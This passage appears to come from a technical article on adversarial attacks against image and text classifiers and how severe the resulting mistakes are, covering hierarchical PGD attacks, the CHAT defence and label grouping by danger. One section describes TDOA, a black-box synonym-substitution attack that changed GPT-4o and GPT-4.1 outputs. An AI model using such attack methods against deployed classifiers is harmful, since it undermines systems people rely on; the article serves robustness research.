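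Both alternatives make less severe mistakes on average than ordinary training, but their mean severity over all images is higher. Karthik and colleagues plotted the errors by severity and found that the hierarchical loss mostly added mild errors and left the number of severe ones about the same.

The mean over all images also has a weakness, because in these tests it rose and fell almost exactly with the fine error rate. The organisers of the ImageNet competition dropped a similar measure for that reason. Counting the errors at each height avoids both problems, and either average can be calculated from the counts.

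Karthik and colleagues also use the tree to make the prediction, choosing the label with the lowest expected distance instead of the most probable label. Suppose a network gives an image probabilities of 0.40 for sneaker, 0.32 for shirt and 0.28 for pullover. Sneaker is the most probable label, but its expected distance in the clothing tree is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, while shirt's is 0.4 × 3 + 0.28 × 1 = 1.48, so the method returns "shirt". They prove that the tree doesn't affect the prediction once a label's probability is above one half. An attack that raises a wrong label's probability above one half would therefore succeed with any tree.

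### Attacks that use the tree

Jeanneret and colleagues built three attacks for iNaturalist-H. Each has a height h that the attacker can set:

- LHA, the lower hierarchical attack, favours wrong species at a distance of at most h.
- GHA, the greater hierarchical attack, favours wrong species at a distance of at least h.
- NHA, the node-based hierarchical attack, treats each group at height h as a single class, scores it by its highest-scoring species, and tries to move the image into another group.

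All three use PGD with 50 steps. GHA with h = 1 includes every wrong species, so it is the same as ordinary PGD. The following results are for a network adversarially trained with a budget of 4/255. The first two columns of figures come from Jeanneret and colleagues, and the last two are calculated from them.

| Attack | Fine accuracy | Average mistake | Mean over all images | Average mistake on images the attack changed |
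|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.40% | 3.21 | 2.20 | – |
| Ordinary PGD | 12.33% | 3.20 | 2.81 | 3.2 |
| LHA, h = 3 | 13.80% | 3.02 | 2.60 | 2.3 |
| LHA, h = 6 | 12.25% | 3.17 | 2.78 | 3.0 |
| GHA, h = 3 | 15.07% | 3.33 | 2.83 | 3.8 |
| GHA, h = 6 | 18.42% | 3.33 | 2.72 | 4.0 |
| NHA, h = 3 | 16.39% | 3.41 | 2.85 | 4.3 |
| NHA, h = 6 | 23.12% | 3.36 | 2.58 | 4.6 |

NHA caused the most severe mistakes but succeeded least often. At h = 6, where it is meant to make the network place a species in the wrong biological kingdom, it left 23.12% of images correctly labelled, nearly twice as many as ordinary PGD. All the attacks on this network had the same limit on distortion, so this result fits the rule that a superclass error never needs less distortion than a fine error.

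The published average mistake hides much of the difference between attacks. The network had already misclassified 68.6% of the photographs before any attack, and Jeanneret and colleagues note that the average includes those errors. They attacked only images that the network got right, so it is possible to subtract the old errors. For NHA at h = 6, this gives

(0.7688 × 3.36 − 0.686 × 3.21) / (0.7688 − 0.686) = 4.6.

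Jeanneret and colleagues also measured severity on successfully attacked images alone. NHA's mistakes were more severe than PGD's by 0.86 to 1.67, which agrees with these calculations. Raising h from 3 to 6 made NHA's new mistakes more severe, but there were fewer of them, so its published average mistake fell from 3.41 to 3.36.

Over all images, NHA at h = 3 did only slightly more damage than ordinary PGD (2.85 against 2.81), because its mistakes were more severe but it succeeded less often. Even its worst mistakes were milder than random ones, which would have an average distance of about 5.5. That average is the sum of the chances that a random wrong species falls outside the true genus, family, order and so on.

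LHA at h = 6 left slightly fewer images correctly labelled than ordinary PGD, although every perturbation it found was also within PGD's budget. The difference is under 0.1 points, but it is another sign that PGD doesn't find every available error.

The same subtraction makes CHAT, the defence that Jeanneret and colleagues propose, look less effective against attacks. CHAT is a curriculum for adversarial training that teaches a network the broad groups first and the species last. Jeanneret and colleagues report that it reduced the severity of attacks by 0.17 on average. At a budget of 4/255, however, CHAT also reduced the average severity of mistakes on clean images by 0.17, from 3.21 to 3.04. NHA at h = 3 changed about 15% of all images with or without CHAT, and the average severity of mistakes on those images was about 4.3 in both cases. At this budget, the milder mistakes under attack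 were largely a result of CHAT making the network better at ordinary classification.

### Does adversarial training make mistakes worse?

Adversarial training protects the fine label, but the mistakes that remain may be more severe. In *Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge*, Abreu, Vaska and Helus (2022) trained several networks on CIFAR-100 and attacked them with increasing l2 budgets. They scored each mistake by the path between the correct and predicted labels in WordNet, a database of word meanings, and also measured the retained share. Both scores followed almost the same trend. The adversarially trained network made considerably worse mistakes than the ordinarily trained one, even on heavily perturbed images.

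Other results are consistent with this. On clean iNaturalist-H photographs, the average mistake was 2.43 for Bertinetto and colleagues' ordinary network and 3.21 for the adversarially trained network in the table above. In Ma and colleagues' CIFAR-100 tests under attack, the retained share implied by their accuracies was also lower with adversarial training.

All of these scores cover errors only, so each network is scored on a different set of images. Under a strong attack, an ordinary network gets nearly everything wrong, including easy images whose closest wrong label is closely related to the right one. A robust network still gets many of those right, so its average comes mostly from harder images. In Ma and colleagues' tests, for example, the adversarially trained network kept more images in the right superclass overall, even though a smaller share of its errors stayed there. Adversarial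 training can therefore make the average mistake worse while reducing the number of severe mistakes.

Abreu and colleagues tried to combine the two kinds of training by first training a network on images perturbed towards labels with similar meanings, then finishing with ordinary training. This network made the mildest mistakes on heavily perturbed images, but some of those perturbations were plainly visible. In one example, the attack added something like a wheel to a ship, and the network classified it as a car. This counts as a severe mistake, although a person might also make it.

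A newer approach accounts for the severity of mistakes in the attack budget instead of the score. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) replaces the usual norm with a "threat" value that can depend on how far apart two classes are in WordNet. A change towards a distant class gets a lower threat value, so more such changes fit within a given limit. As a result, a network that confuses a foxhound with a fire engine gets a lower robust accuracy than one that confuses two breeds of hound. This makes the method less suitable for studying imperceptibility, because two equally visible changes can have different threat values and the limit no longer measures visibility alone.

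### When only the broad labels stay fixed

In *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) attack text classifiers whose fine labels, unlike those discussed so far, aren't a fixed list. Some return several emotions for one sentence, and the number varies. A language model asked to choose from "joy", "love", "anger" and a few others may answer "happy", which isn't on the list. The broad label, such as "positive", is more stable.

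The TDOA attack creates its own superclasses. It sends 50 texts to the target model, converts each text and its returned labels into a list of numbers, and sorts these lists into three clusters with K-means, a standard grouping method. It then trains a substitute model to predict the clusters. To attack a sentence, it replaces words with synonyms that push the substitute model towards the cluster farthest from the sentence's meaning. It stops when the predicted cluster changes or the text's similarity to the original falls to 0.94. The attacker hopes that a change of cluster will also change the target's fine labels.

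In a mapped classifier, a new superclass always means a new fine label. That isn't guaranteed here, because the clusters belong to the substitute model. In Wang and colleagues' example, a text labelled "disappointment", "annoyance", "remorse" and "surprise" falls into a negative cluster. An attack that makes it look positive or neutral may leave "surprise" in place. They score such cases by the share of original labels that disappear, so losing the other three would count as 75%.

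With one query to the target per text, the attack removed between 29% and 53% of the labels across three classifiers and two datasets. It also changed the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on an average of 45.5% of texts from a set of Twitter messages. Without aiming at the farthest cluster, the rate was 37.1%. Aiming at that cluster also distorted the texts more, lowering their average similarity to the originals from 0.978 to 0.969.

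In Jeanneret and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, aiming at distant groups reduced the success rate. The difference probably comes from the attackers' access to the model. Jeanneret and colleagues' attacks used the network's gradients and had a fixed budget, so a distant target only made the task harder. TDOA works without access to the model's internals and relies on a substitute. A text pushed well past the substitute's boundary is more likely to cross the attacked model's boundary as well.

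Neither of TDOA's scores measures superclass errors. A change from "joy" to "love" counts as a success, and under the definition for language models, so does a change from "joy" to "happy". Measuring how often the broad emotion changed would require a fixed table of emotions made independently of the attack.

### Similarity, meaning or danger

Labels can be grouped mainly by how things look, what they are or how much harm a mix-up would do. A network's mistakes are most likely to stay within a group when the groups are based on appearance. Bertinetto and colleagues shuffled the labels in their trees and retrained the networks, and the mistakes became much more severe as measured by the shuffled trees. They conclude that the data may limit how far training can enforce a grouping chosen for a particular application. If two objects look alike but belong to different superclasses, an attacker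 needs only a small perturbation to make the classifier mistake one for the other.

Groups based on meaning are convenient because WordNet and biological classification already exist, but they can be a poor guide to harm. Bertinetto and colleagues motivate their work with a self-driving car, for which mistaking a lamppost for a tree matters much less than mistaking a person for a tree. But people and trees are both living things and a lamppost is not, so the dangerous mistake can count as the milder one in a hierarchy based on meaning. Abreu and colleagues give the example of a home robot that puts a phone in the dishwasher after mistaking it for a plate, and that harm also has little to do with taxonomy.

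Grouping labels by danger is the most relevant choice for a safety test, but also the most laborious. Abreu and colleagues note that setting penalties by hand becomes unwieldy as the number of classes grows. Ten classes have 90 possible mistakes, counting each direction separately, and the 1,010 species of iNaturalist-H have more than a million. The direction can matter, because calling a melanoma harmless is worse than calling a harmless mole a melanoma. Superclass tables and hierarchical distances treat these two mistakes alike. A table of penalties can score them differently, and Karthik and colleagues' decision rule would work with one in place of the tree.

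For most systems, a full table rating the severity of every confusion is unnecessary. An engineer testing a self-driving car could list the few confusions that would cause a crash and count only those as successful attacks. The engineer has to make the list before running the attack, because choosing the groups afterwards can make the same predictions look robust or fragile.
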